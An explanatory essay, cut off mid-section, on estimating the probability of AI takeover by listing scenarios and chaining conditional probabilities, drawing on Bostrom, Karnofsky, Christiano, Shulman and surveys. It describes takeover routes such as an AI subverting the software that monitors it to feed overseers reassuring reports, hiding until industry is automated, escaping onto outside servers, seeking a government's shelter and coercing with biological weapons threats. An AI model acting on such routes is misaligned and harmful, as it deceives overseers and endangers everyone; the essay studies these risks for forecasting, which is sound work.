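# How to estimate the probability that AI could overpower humanity by listing concrete takeover scenarios

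## The question, and what counts as a takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems, acting against human wishes, gain power that all humans together can no longer reverse. Humans may or may not survive it. No past event is similar enough to estimate a frequency from, so a probability estimate has to combine judgements about smaller questions, such as how AI systems behave, how governments respond, and how long a data centre can keep running without deliveries of spare parts.

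The usual worry is that an AI system can end up pursuing an aim its makers never intended, because developers train modern systems on data and feedback instead of writing out every rule. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption help with many aims, so a capable enough system might seek them and resist people who try to take them away. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that this story needs neither consciousness nor hatred of people, and that it is conditional, so not every capable system must behave this way.

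"How likely is AI to overpower humanity?" is too vague a question to answer directly. One way to make it answerable is to split it into scenarios, each a sequence of events specific enough to assign a probability to every step, and then work out what the AI would have to survive, what it would need to run on, and what it would have to control in each. The calculation is short but easy to get wrong.

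### Conditional probability and the chain rule

A conditional probability, written P(B | A), is the probability of B given that A has happened.

Take a traveller who needs a train and then a ferry, with invented figures for 100 winter days. The train arrives on time on 80 of them. On those 80 days the ferry sails 72 times, so the probability of a sailing given a punctual train is 72/80, or 0.9. The traveller gets across on 72 days in 100, which is also what multiplication gives:

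P(train and ferry) = P(train) × P(ferry | train) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

This is the chain rule. It extends to any number of steps, provided that each new probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

The chance of catching both is the train's 0.8 multiplied by the ferry's record on days when the train is on time, not by its overall record. Storms delay trains and also keep ferries in port, so the ferry sails on only 4 of the 20 days with a late train, and on 76 of 100 days overall. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.76 gives about 0.61, well below the true 0.72, because it treats train and ferry as unrelated when a single storm stops both (risk analysts call this a common cause). Sienicki and Sienicki, who use the chain rule for AI catastrophes, note that it doesn't require the steps to be independent. The conditional probabilities already account for the dependence.

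### The four factors

For a single takeover scenario the chain has four links:

P = A × C × R × H

A is the probability that, by some chosen date, an AI system or a group of them tries, openly or in secret, to take over. For that to happen, people must build a system capable of the scenario, it must have an aim that conflicts with theirs, they must fail to catch and correct it in time, and it must act.

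C is the probability, given an attempt, that enough of the AI survives the counterstrike. The counterstrike is anything humans do to disable the AI once they know of the attempt, from switching off servers to using military force. If the attempt stays secret to the end, there is no counterstrike, so C is close to 1 and the difficulty lies in the other factors.

R is the probability that an AI keeps the supplies and labour it needs, given that it attempts a takeover and survives. It would need replacement chips, fuel for power stations, and people or machines to do repairs.

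H is the probability that, given all of that, the AI holds and expands enough resources to prevail. An AI can survive the first months and still lose gradually.

If, for illustration, A is 0.2, C is 0.3, R is 0.5 and H is 0.4, the product is 0.012, or 1.2%. The product of C, R and H alone is 0.06, or 6%, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds once it has begun.

The conditions matter here, as they did with the ferry. An AI that has survived a counterstrike is probably unusually able or well hidden, so R should be higher for it than for an AI picked at random. An estimator who pictures a new average AI at each step multiplies numbers that belong to four different AIs and gets a result that is too low. It is just as easy to get a result that is too high by picturing a nearly all-powerful AI from the start and setting C, R and H close to 1, without lowering A to reflect how much less likely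 such a system is to exist by the chosen date.

People disagree about whether this kind of decomposition helps at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reports that supporters say spelling out intermediate steps forces critics to name the step they disbelieve, while sceptics reply that individually plausible steps can make up an implausible whole. The arithmetic supports the sceptics for any one story, since four steps at 70% each multiply to only 24%. But that is a reason to show the multiplication, and it doesn't lower the chance that a different story comes true.

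### Takeover, loss of control, mass death

The wording of the event can change the answer more than any of the four factors. "Against human wishes" excludes a coup that a general stages with obedient machines, because a human holds power at the end, even though the coup might be a disaster. The phrase refers only to what people want and implies nothing about an AI's inner life. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) similarly explains in a footnote that an "unintentional" loss of control is one that no human intended. "All humans together" excludes much smaller events, such as a company losing track of one of its own models.

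"No longer reverse" is the hardest part of the definition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the broader term "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the report's definition, under which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The incident-management paper bases its whole framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible", and adds that the impossible cases need not end in extinction. Only the impossible cases count as takeovers here. If people fought AI systems for three years and won with terrible losses, that would be a loss of control under the report's definition but a failed takeover attempt under the one used here. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*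 (2026) uses a weaker test, "no clear path to regaining control", which a loss of control lasting only a month could meet.

Humans could also lose control without any AI attacking them. In what the literature calls passive loss of control, people hand over one decision after another because the machines are cheaper or better, or because competitors have already done it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an outcome in which AI systems supply most economic value and run most of government, and citizens struggle to keep basic autonomy within their own states. If no system attempts a takeover along the way, A is zero and so is the product, however bad the result. This zero is not evidence that the gradual path is unlikely, because the formula does not cover it. An estimator who cares about that path has to estimate it separately.

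The boundary of what counts as a takeover is blurry. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys how writers use the term "loss of control" and finds that many never establish what control is. It cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes AI systems that actively exercise power over people (domination), systems that undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), and systems that play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Domination by systems that sought it fits the four factors neatly, but disenfranchisement might come about with everyone's consent. The paper itself argues that control comes in levels, and that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. If so, a yes-or-no definition of takeover draws a line across a continuum, and where the line falls is a convention. The definition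 is still useful, because a probability needs an event that either happens or does not.

Takeover also differs from extinction and mass death. Extinction requires more than takeover does, since humans live in widely scattered places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to wreck global institutions would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone. Mass death can require less than takeover. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, considers an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions of people without taking over. He calls the capacity for such harm a "major strategic advantage", with ten million deaths as the threshold for catastrophe. In the four-factor formula, such an attempt fails at C, R or H and adds nothing to P. P may therefore overstate the risk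 of mass death in some scenarios and understate it in others.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), estimated these events separately when he published his guesses in 2023. He put AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for a later takeover by smarter systems that those AIs build. He gave an 11% chance that more than half of humans die because of a takeover. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for most people dying in other ways, such as more destructive wars, and 15% for other irreversible damage, such as a permanent dystopia.

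Someone quoting "Christiano's estimate" could therefore correctly give 11%, 22% or 46%. Dividing 11 by 22 suggests he thinks most people would die in about half of all takeovers. One reader noticed that the 11% counts only deaths within the ten years, while the 22% has no stated time limit, so half is a minimum. But Christiano said in the same discussion that nearly all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years. He also asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure and said they change from day to day.

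Christiano's definition also differs slightly from the one above. He counts it as a takeover if AI systems govern the world and people failed to build systems that share their values or care much about helping them. This doesn't require the AI systems to attempt a takeover, so some of his 22% may belong to the gradual path.

Two economists use the word more loosely still. In Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, takeover means that AI makes the most important decisions and humans can't interfere, even if humans gave up those decisions voluntarily and the AI serves them well. They chain four probabilities: AI that outperforms humans at all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), it takes over (p₂), its goals conflict with human flourishing (p₃), or its goals start out well but it cannot correct them when they go wrong (p₄). "Doom", in their sense of extinction or permanent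 disempowerment, then has two routes:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Their illustrative inputs show that the probabilities of takeover and doom can differ widely. With 0.5 at every step, takeover has a probability of 25% and doom about 19%. With arrival at 1, takeover at 0.8 and each of the two failures at 0.1, takeover rises to 80% while doom falls to about 15%. A headline that reported only the 80% could make someone with the second set of estimates seem extremely pessimistic.

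### Would an AI try, and could it succeed?

Factor A depends mostly on motive and opportunity, while C, R and H are about ability. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, separated ability from motive in a 2022 essay by assuming the motive. He asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if, for some strange reason, humans kept designing ones that coordinate to overthrow it. By defeat he literally meant that everyone is dead, enslaved or forcibly contained.

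Karnofsky's argument for "yes" relies on the number of AIs rather than on superhuman genius. Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. He assumes a system with roughly human abilities that takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetic operations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. The amount of computation used to train it could then run it for 10¹⁶ seconds, around 300 million years, so its owner could run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, before the copies earn any money for more hardware. He responds to the objection that people could switch off the servers by arguing that the AIs would secure a protected base, an "AI headquarters", from which to grow.

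Readers asked why AIs that different companies built for different purposes would coordinate toward the same goal, and whether even a small difference in goals might break up their alliance. Karnofsky answered that similar training could well make AIs more like one another than like people, though he did not claim to know. The objection doesn't affect his conditional conclusion, which assumes coordination, but an estimator has to lower A to account for the possibility that AIs won't coordinate.

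Safety researchers also assess what AI systems can do separately from what they tend to do. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists both abilities that undermine control and propensity, meaning how often and why AI systems use those abilities, as subjects of study. Experts do not agree on which combination or level of capabilities a loss of control would require, according to the *International AI Safety Report*.

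The separation is helpful but imperfect. Karnofsky takes the AIs as they are and supposes that they are hostile. C, R and H are instead conditional on an attempt that actually occurs, and an AI that can plan can partly choose when to make one. Karnofsky expects hostile systems to behave well and wait for a good opening, as rebels do before a revolution. Attempts would then occur mostly when success is likely, so the success rate among actual attempts would be higher than the rate for a randomly chosen hostile AI.

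But an AI might also act early. Sotala suggests that one might defect merely to gain some autonomy, or to protect itself against more powerful AIs, without any plan to take over the world. Under the definitions here, that counts as an attempt only once the AI aims at takeover. Or an AI might accept poor odds because it expects its developers to replace it soon. It's hard to say which effect is larger. An estimator should at least write down what sort of AI makes the attempt, because if A is high due to desperate early attempts, C is low.

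### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question of whether AI could overpower humanity its standard form in *Superintelligence* (2014), with the term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short encyclopedia entry, adds that the advantage is relative to the surroundings, so a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also says that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from attack.

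Readers of the book argued over examples in *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a session of an online reading group. One participant offered the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice brought down empires of millions. Others answered that disease and large numbers of local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The same participant proposed the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. The reply was that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of a few cities might not have defeated it.

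Christiano also took part, as a sceptic. He pointed out that an AI project with a billion-dollar budget would remain smaller than the world's militaries even if it multiplied its productivity by 1,000. He also thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with seizing theirs. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capability jumped rapidly and unexpectedly. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal, or if it can gain the upper hand over a well-chosen fraction of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. The 22% estimate Christiano gave nine years later doesn't contradict his earlier position, because AI systems could come to govern the world without any single project pulling far ahead of everyone else.

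An AI has a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, if three of the four factors, C, R and H, are all close to 1, whether or not it ever uses that advantage. The scenario method replaces this threshold with a probability, which matters because an AI could act without being certain of success. One member of the reading group observed that the United States would probably have refused a gamble with equal chances of global supremacy and ruin, but that an AI without human caution about risk might take it.

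### What to fix in writing

An estimator has to settle several things before choosing any number, starting with whether the event is takeover as defined above, some wider loss of control, or deaths above a stated count.

The question also needs an end date. The probability of a takeover by 2035 is a poor guide to the probability of one ever happening. Christiano's figures cover the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so converting them into a probability by 2050 also requires an estimate of when it will arrive. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that figures with different horizons, endpoints or conditions can't be combined directly. They also point out that failure to recover by a given date does not prove that recovery is impossible. The question can therefore be settled only if it uses a stand-in for "no longer reverse", such as a fixed number of years without effective human resistance.

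The estimator must also say which AI systems count. Christiano's estimate of the probability of takeover would fall from 22% to 15% if it left out systems built by other AIs. The estimator must then decide whether to count AI systems that work for human conspirators, particularly if those systems might later discard the conspirators.

Last, an estimate needs stated conditions, including whether it assumes that AI attempts a takeover and what it assumes people do to prevent one. Christiano's 15% for human-built systems takes account of the efforts he expects people to make. He said it would be more like 50% with no effort at all to avoid takeover, though he doubted that "no effort" could even be coherently imagined. A commenter in the same discussion gave 95% or more for disaster if the precautions people try prove insufficient. The commenter and Christiano partly disagree, but the commenter's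 figure also assumes that the precautions have already failed.

The question "What are the chances that AI takes over?" is badly specified. One person may answer it for the next five years, another for the whole century, and a third may think it is about jobs.

A better version, with dates chosen only as an example, reads like this:

> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2045, AI systems that no human group directs will attempt a takeover and, as a result, gain power that all humans together cannot reverse? Power counts as irreversible if humans have no effective means of removing it during the five years after the AI systems gain it. The question includes AI systems built by people or by other AI systems, and takeovers that people survive. The estimate assumes whatever precautions people actually adopt.

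The conditional question begins "Given that such an attempt starts by 31 December 2045" and needs a separate deadline for the outcome, because an attempt that starts in the last week of 2045 might not end until 2047. If the illustrative scenario above were the only possible one, and its attempt ended before the 2045 date, the answer would be 1.2% for the full question and 6% for the conditional one.

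## How to draw up a list of scenarios

AI could take over in more than one way, so an estimator has to list the possible scenarios, estimate the probability of each and add up the probabilities. The sum is right only if the list includes every important scenario and no possible future fits more than one of them.

A list also gives doubters something specific to dispute. Nobody can check a probability of extinction that comes without a mechanism. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in a survey about human extinction. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey named no mechanism and was unclear about what the imagined AI could do and when. Katja Grace, who led the survey, fairly replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern.

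Estimators need a more complete list than planners do, because their total won't include the probability of any scenario they leave out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* advises officials to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding to prepare for. A planner can drop a scenario if the preparations for another one cover it.

### Sorting by dimensions

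One way to build a list is to choose a few features that could differ between takeovers and then combine the possibilities. The best-known published scenarios differ in whether AI capabilities jump suddenly or rise gradually, whether one AI takes over or many do, and what goes wrong with the AIs' goals.

Researchers distinguish two ways an AI system could end up with the wrong goals. In outer misalignment, developers train the system toward the wrong objective, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. In inner misalignment, the system learns a different objective from the one developers trained it toward. The usual comparison is human evolution, which selected for passing on genes but produced people who care about many other things.

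Seven scenarios come up often. In the "brain in a box", familiar from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one AI quickly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. The AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined a "flash economy", in which several systems become superintelligent over a few months and each runs much of an industry. They agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into conical sectors to avoid fighting. His "production web" ends similarly but takes years. Its machines maximise output until they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water.

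Christiano contributed three gradual scenarios. AI systems might pursue easy-to-measure goals, such as reported life satisfaction, while human influence fades without a clear turning point. They might learn to make the world look good to human judges, and eventually control the sensors because that is easier than improving the world. Or they might come to seek influence, obey while they are weak, and stop obeying during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a "soft takeoff", in which progress is gradual but one AI buys enough hardware and improves itself enough to leave its competitors behind.

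| | Wrong training objective | System learns a different objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden, one AI | Brain in a box | Brain in a box |
| Sudden, many AIs | Flash economy | (none) |
| Gradual, one AI | Soft takeoff | Soft takeoff |
| Gradual, many AIs | Easy-to-measure goals; looking good to judges; production web | Influence-seeking |

The grid has an empty cell for scenarios in which many AIs that learned an unintended objective suddenly become more capable. For example, a developer might run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same unintended objective, and then install an upgrade that makes every copy far more capable within weeks. Someone collecting stories from books and essays could easily have missed this scenario.

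But a cell isn't yet a scenario we can use, because it contains no steps to assign probabilities to. Stories in the same cell can also differ greatly. The three in the bottom left cell differ in how far the training objective is from what people want, which affects who survives. AI systems with easy-to-measure goals might leave some people alone, while the production web eventually destroys what people need to live.

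Speed also affects which of the four factors is most in doubt. In a sudden scenario the AI starts with almost nothing, so it needs extraordinary ability to get through C, R and H. In a gradual scenario AI systems may already run factories and power stations when they turn on people, so they need less ability to succeed. The estimator then has to explain why companies and governments kept installing such systems for years, perhaps despite a series of accidents. The usual explanation is competition, and an estimator who doubts it should lower A for the gradual scenarios.

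### Working back from the outcome

A fault tree starts with an outcome, called the "top event", and works back to the conditions that could produce it. Engineers use fault trees to study failures in nuclear power plants and other complex systems. Logic gates connect the top event to the events below it. According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, the event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events below it occurs, and the event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur.

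Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built such a tree for one family of scenarios. People create a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is superintelligent, gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions sit below the top event, and all six must hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
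- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails, whether it consists of limits on the AI's growth, restrictions on its contact with the world or other AIs that police it.
- Human efforts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the AI from acting on them.

Further down, the tree uses OR gates for alternatives. For example, a seed AI might be a new design, a digital copy of a human brain, or some "other" kind. Barrett and Baum add such catch-all branches at many points. They assign no probabilities because they consider many of the inputs too uncertain to quantify without much more research.

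At an AND gate, the estimator multiplies conditional probabilities, as in the chain rule. At an OR gate with two inputs, the calculation is

P(X or Y) = P(X) + P(Y) − P(X and Y)

where the last term removes the cases that the first two both count.

Choosing the wrong gate can distort the estimate more than choosing slightly wrong numbers. Barrett and Baum could not tell whether some of the gates in their section on safe goals should be AND or OR, so they labelled them "AND/OR?". Suppose, as an invented example, that two safety measures each have a 30% chance of failing, independently of each other. If either measure is enough to keep the AI safe, disaster requires both to fail (an AND gate), and its probability is 9%. If safety needs both measures, one failure is enough for disaster (an OR gate), and the probability is 51%. Barrett and Baum suggest trying each version of the gate and perhaps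 giving each a probability.

Barrett and Baum's tree needs two changes before it can be used to estimate the probability of takeover. Its top event is too narrow, because they assume, without endorsing the view, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe. For this estimate, the top event needs to include any takeover, even if the AI then harms nobody. The tree also covers only AI that improves itself to superintelligence, so it leaves out Karnofsky's scenario of hundreds of millions of roughly human-level AI copies. The "other seed AI" branch doesn't cover that scenario either, because it is below a gate that excludes it. The tree therefore needs a catch-all branch directly under the top event as well as further down.

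### Working forward from a first event

An event tree runs in the opposite direction, from a first event through the events that could follow, with a conditional probability on every branch. The branches leaving each point must cover every possibility, so their probabilities add up to 1.

A scenario can usefully begin with an AI subverting the software that trains, monitors and restricts AI systems. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the researcher Carl Shulman how AI systems could concretely take over, and Shulman said he would watch this software because it all runs on computers that a capable AI might subvert. People could then keep receiving reassuring reports after they had lost the means to stop what came next.

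Here is a small tree that starts there, with invented probabilities.

An AI that aims at takeover secretly gains control of the software that should restrain it.

- The AI acts openly before machines can run the industry it depends on: 0.5.
- The AI waits: 0.5.
  - People discover it before machines can run that industry: 0.6, or 0.30 overall. It has to act early or lose.
  - Nobody discovers it, but machines still can't run the industry by the end date: 0.2, or 0.10 overall.
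  - Nobody discovers it, and machines become able to run the industry: 0.2, or 0.10 overall. The AI can now act from a much stronger position.

The probabilities of the four endpoints add up to 1. Someone collecting stories would probably leave out the endpoint in which nothing happens before the end date, because it makes a poor story. Hidden action counts as an attempt, so the AI has already made an attempt in the first line. The tree is therefore conditional on A, and an early discovery lowers C.

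Fault trees are good for finding conditions that every route to takeover shares, such as somewhere for the AI to run. Event trees handle timing better. For example, a discovery can have very different consequences depending on whether it comes before or after machines can run the industry. An estimator can use both, working backward from a takeover to find the requirements and forward to put them in order.

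### Early attempts, late attempts and five types of scenario

An attempt is early if it comes before machines can run the industry that AI depends on, and late if it comes after. If an attempt begins in secret, its date is when it comes into the open or, if it never does, when people can no longer reverse it.

An AI that acts early has intelligence but little equipment, so Shulman expects it to favour methods that depend more on knowledge than on machinery. Giant server farms are limited in number and their locations are known, so an AI may do better to wait unnoticed while people supply and expand them. But an AI that waits may be discovered, or replaced by newer systems. Shulman presents the early routes mainly as possibilities for AI systems that can't or won't wait.

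The later estimates use five types of scenario, distinguished by what the AI relies on to get past human resistance.

The AI may rely on breaking out onto outside computers, where its copies run beyond the control of the people who trained it. These copies could steal money and hire people under false pretences. Shulman cites the North Korean government as a precedent, since it raises revenue through digital theft even though its capabilities are far weaker than those of the United States or China. He also concedes that nobody builds a national military by stealing tens of billions of dollars. A breakout gives the AI computers to run on and people to employ, but it doesn't by itself supply factories or power stations.

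In a hidden build-up, the AI stays where it is and appears to cooperate until machines run industry and perhaps the armed forces. Takeover may then involve little more than a largely automated military disobeying a government order. Patel asked why people would ever build such a force, and Shulman answered that the great powers distrust each other. A country that is a year or two ahead can hold back, but when rivals are close, each may fear that the other will automate first. Hidden build-up is the main late scenario. If people uncover it halfway, the AI has to fall back on one of the early routes.

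A government or faction may also protect an AI in exchange for technology. Shulman suggests that countries behind in AI might be tempted, especially if they believe that someone else will take the offer if they refuse. Patel hopes that no government would be so stupid, though he acknowledges that an AI could pose as a human group. Shulman points out that the local allies who helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs later came under Spanish rule themselves. Protecting an AI leads to takeover only if the AI similarly ends up with power that its protectors can't take back.

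In a coercion scenario, the AI threatens mass harm to prevent a counterstrike. Shulman's main example is biological weapons, because they need less heavy equipment than nuclear ones, and he compares the standoff to nuclear deterrence. Patel objected that a government should prefer terrible losses to surrendering all its power to an AI. Shulman replied that the actual choice would be between certain death now and a promise of good treatment that might be true. The threat could give the AI time to build equipment that no longer depends on people, though Shulman doesn't claim that the threat alone would be enough to take over the world.

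The fifth type is gradual handover without force. The clearest version is *Takeover Not Required*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt before AI becomes too powerful to control. The essay is part of a series that doesn't claim to speak for the whole institute. It argues that the system powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably be the best one available, and that people plug the best available system into everything. If two investment firms have equally good trading AIs, but one has a team check every recommendation while the other follows its AI blindly, the second firm makes far more trades and earns far more money.

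Taking control back then becomes harder every year. If a hospital saves 100 patients a week without AI and 200 with it, removing the AI would mean 100 more deaths a week. The MIRI essay also recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics objected to the cost and the danger, and the country settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The essay acknowledges that a tribute is a much weaker reason to switch something off than a threat to everyone's life, but argues that people will act on such a threat only if they agree it is real, and that organised opposition will form against any measure so disruptive. This argument is better evidence that a shutdown would come late than that none would come.

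A purely gradual handover is not a takeover as defined here, because no AI acts against human wishes. In the essay's scenario, though, the AI systems eventually become able to commandeer the economy for their own purposes. If they do so against human wishes, that is a late takeover attempt and belongs under hidden build-up. Only the case with no attempt needs its own line in the list, outside the takeover total.

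### Keeping the scenarios apart

Shulman calls these methods a portfolio, and an AI could easily combine several of them. It might escape, find a friendly government and then threaten everyone else. If that scenario appears under three headings, the estimator counts its probability three times.

Suppose the breakout scenario has a 3% probability of ending in takeover and the shelter scenario has 2% (both figures are invented), but one percentage point of each comes from the same story, in which escaped copies find a protector. Adding the two probabilities counts that story twice and gives 5%, when the correct total is 4%.

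The simplest way to keep scenarios from overlapping is to write down a rule for classifying futures before estimating any probabilities. One rule that works is to classify each future by what the AI mainly relies on when people first learn of the attempt, or when the takeover becomes irreversible if they never learn of it. For example, if escaped copies already have a government's protection when people learn of the attempt, that future counts as shelter. If they find a protector only afterwards, it counts as breakout, and the protection raises C or R within that scenario. Other rules would work too, as long as they put each future in exactly one scenario.

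If more than one attempt could happen before the end date, the estimator should also count only the first that succeeds. A takeover is irreversible by definition, so there is at most one first success, and the probabilities of the different routes to it can be added together. But an earlier attempt can affect a later one. A failed attempt in 2031 might frighten governments into restricting AI, which would make another attempt in 2036 less likely, or it might wreck the institutions that would have imposed the restrictions. An estimator who lists both dates should say which effect is more likely.

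Scenarios should also be about equally broad. A list shouldn't include both "an AI takes over by stealth" and "an AI takes over by secretly redesigning one company's robots", because the first covers the second.

### The chess objection

A more basic objection is that listing scenarios is futile. Someone playing a far stronger chess player can be almost sure of losing but unable to say how, because anyone who could predict the stronger player's moves would be just as strong. On this view, an AI capable of overpowering humanity would do it in a way nobody had written down, so we would learn little from a list of scenarios people can imagine.

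Patel raised this with Shulman, who answered with a rule of thumb. If an event is quite likely, people should be able to produce coherent rough outlines of how it could happen, much as anyone can draw typical samples from a distribution. The outlines don't have to predict each step. A weaker chess player can understand that strong players build up a better position and later convert it into captures and checks, without foreseeing any particular game. Similarly, nobody can name in advance the software flaw an AI would exploit, but people know a good deal about how computer security fails and how politicians gain allies. They can also ask how far an AI would get if it were only as good at politics as effective human politicians, a level of skill Shulman treats as a lower bound.

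The reply is mostly convincing. Confidence about the chess game comes from a long record of strong players beating weak ones from the same starting position. There is no such record for takeovers, and the starting positions aren't equal. A grandmaster with a lone king can't beat a beginner who has a full set of pieces, and an AI that needs people to deliver its spare parts may be at a similar disadvantage. The estimator is trying to work out whether superior skill can overcome that disadvantage, so the chess analogy can't settle the question.

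Even an AI that uses a surprising method needs computers to run on, electricity, repairs and some way to keep people from destroying all of these. C, R and H can therefore rule out many routes that nobody has imagined, or at least make them less likely. An advanced enough AI might reduce its needs through unexpected inventions, which is a reason to keep those probabilities above zero.

Shulman's rule applies only to events that are quite likely. If takeover has a probability of 1%, most honest attempts to imagine it should run into trouble, so running into trouble does little to help distinguish 1% from 0.01%. A fluent story doesn't show that an event is likely either, because vivid detail can make a scenario feel more probable than it is. The objection is also right that a capable AI would probably have better options than any on the list, so the listed scenarios can't account for the whole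 probability of takeover.

### How much to leave for unlisted scenarios

People are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees*, using tree diagrams of the reasons a car fails to start. One full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief or vandalism, and "all other problems". They showed this tree to experienced mechanics and asked them to imagine 100 cases of a car that won't start and say how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

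Removing branches from a diagram doesn't change why cars break down. If the first group had put 40 cases on the three branches and 5 under "all other problems" (these figures are invented), the second group, whose diagram lacked those branches, should have put about 45 under "all other problems". In the experiment, that category grew by less than it should have, which means the second group partly overlooked the missing causes. Mechanics were insensitive to the omissions, as students were, despite their knowledge of cars. People who estimate the probability of an AI takeover have no comparable experience to draw on.

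Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two makes its contents seem more important. A list with four kinds of breakout and one kind of coercion will therefore tend to make breakout look more likely, regardless of the evidence. An estimator can limit this effect by estimating the probability of each of the five types as a whole before dividing any of them.

*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations for why the "all other" category ends up too small. Missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure what "all other" covers, or they may find the tree credible enough to assume that it is complete. Someone who writes their own list can still fail to think of some routes, so it helps to ask a second person to write a list without seeing the first. If one list has eight routes, the other has six, and four appear on both,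 a standard method for estimating animal populations suggests about 8 × 6 / 4 = 12 routes, two of which are on neither list. The method assumes that the lists are independent. Two people who have read the same books will overlap too much, so the true number is probably higher. The method also ignores how likely each route is.

A survey from August 2020 gives some idea of how much probability specialists set aside. It went to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They supposed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, and divided 100% among five scenarios and an "other" category. On average they gave:

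- 16% to a single AI that quickly becomes capable of world domination
- 16% to AI systems that seek influence and then turn on people
- 18% to AI systems that pursue easy-to-measure goals
- 26% to war and deliberate misuse together
- 25% to "other" scenarios

The averages sum to 101% because of rounding. They don't show how much the respondents disagreed. Every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent, and 89% of respondents gave at least two scenarios 10% or less. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant they had answered at random.

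An estimate of takeover can't reuse the survey's 25% for "other" directly, because the survey also includes war and misuse, which are human acts. Without those two, "other" makes up 25 of the remaining 75 points, or a third. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals may not involve any AI attempting a takeover, and leaving it out too raises the share to 25 of 57, or about 44%. The right figure is probably below 44%, because some respondents used "other" for variations on the named scenarios, and some of what they put there may not be takeover at all. The five types used here are also broader than the survey's scenarios, so they should cover more of what the survey counted as "other".

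The history of the subject is a reason not to set the probability of unlisted scenarios too low. Apart from the scenario of a single dominant AI, almost all those that researchers discussed in 2020 had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. A list drawn up from the literature in 2015 might well have included only that scenario, which specialists in 2020 gave an average probability of 16%.

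A quarter to two-fifths of the total seems defensible, though nobody can derive it. The share applies to the whole total, including the unlisted part:

total = listed / (1 − u)

where u is the share for unlisted scenarios. If the listed scenarios add up to 6%, again an invented figure, then u = 0.25 gives 8% and u = 0.4 gives 10%. Adding a quarter of the listed 6% gives only 7.5%, which would leave unlisted scenarios with a fifth of the total. Whatever share the estimator chooses, it should stand as its own line in the list, so that anyone who thinks the five types cover nearly everything, or very little, can change it and see what happens.

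## Whether the AI would survive a human counterstrike

Unless an AI keeps its attempt secret to the end, people will try to stop it, whether or not anyone had thought of its method in advance. C, the chance that enough of the AI survives, has two parts, because the counterstrike may come too late or never, or it may come in time and miss too much:

C = P(no strike in time) + P(strike in time) × P(enough survives | strike in time)

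"In time" means while a strike could still work. That deadline may come hours or months after people learn of the attempt.

### Detect, attribute, authorise, carry out

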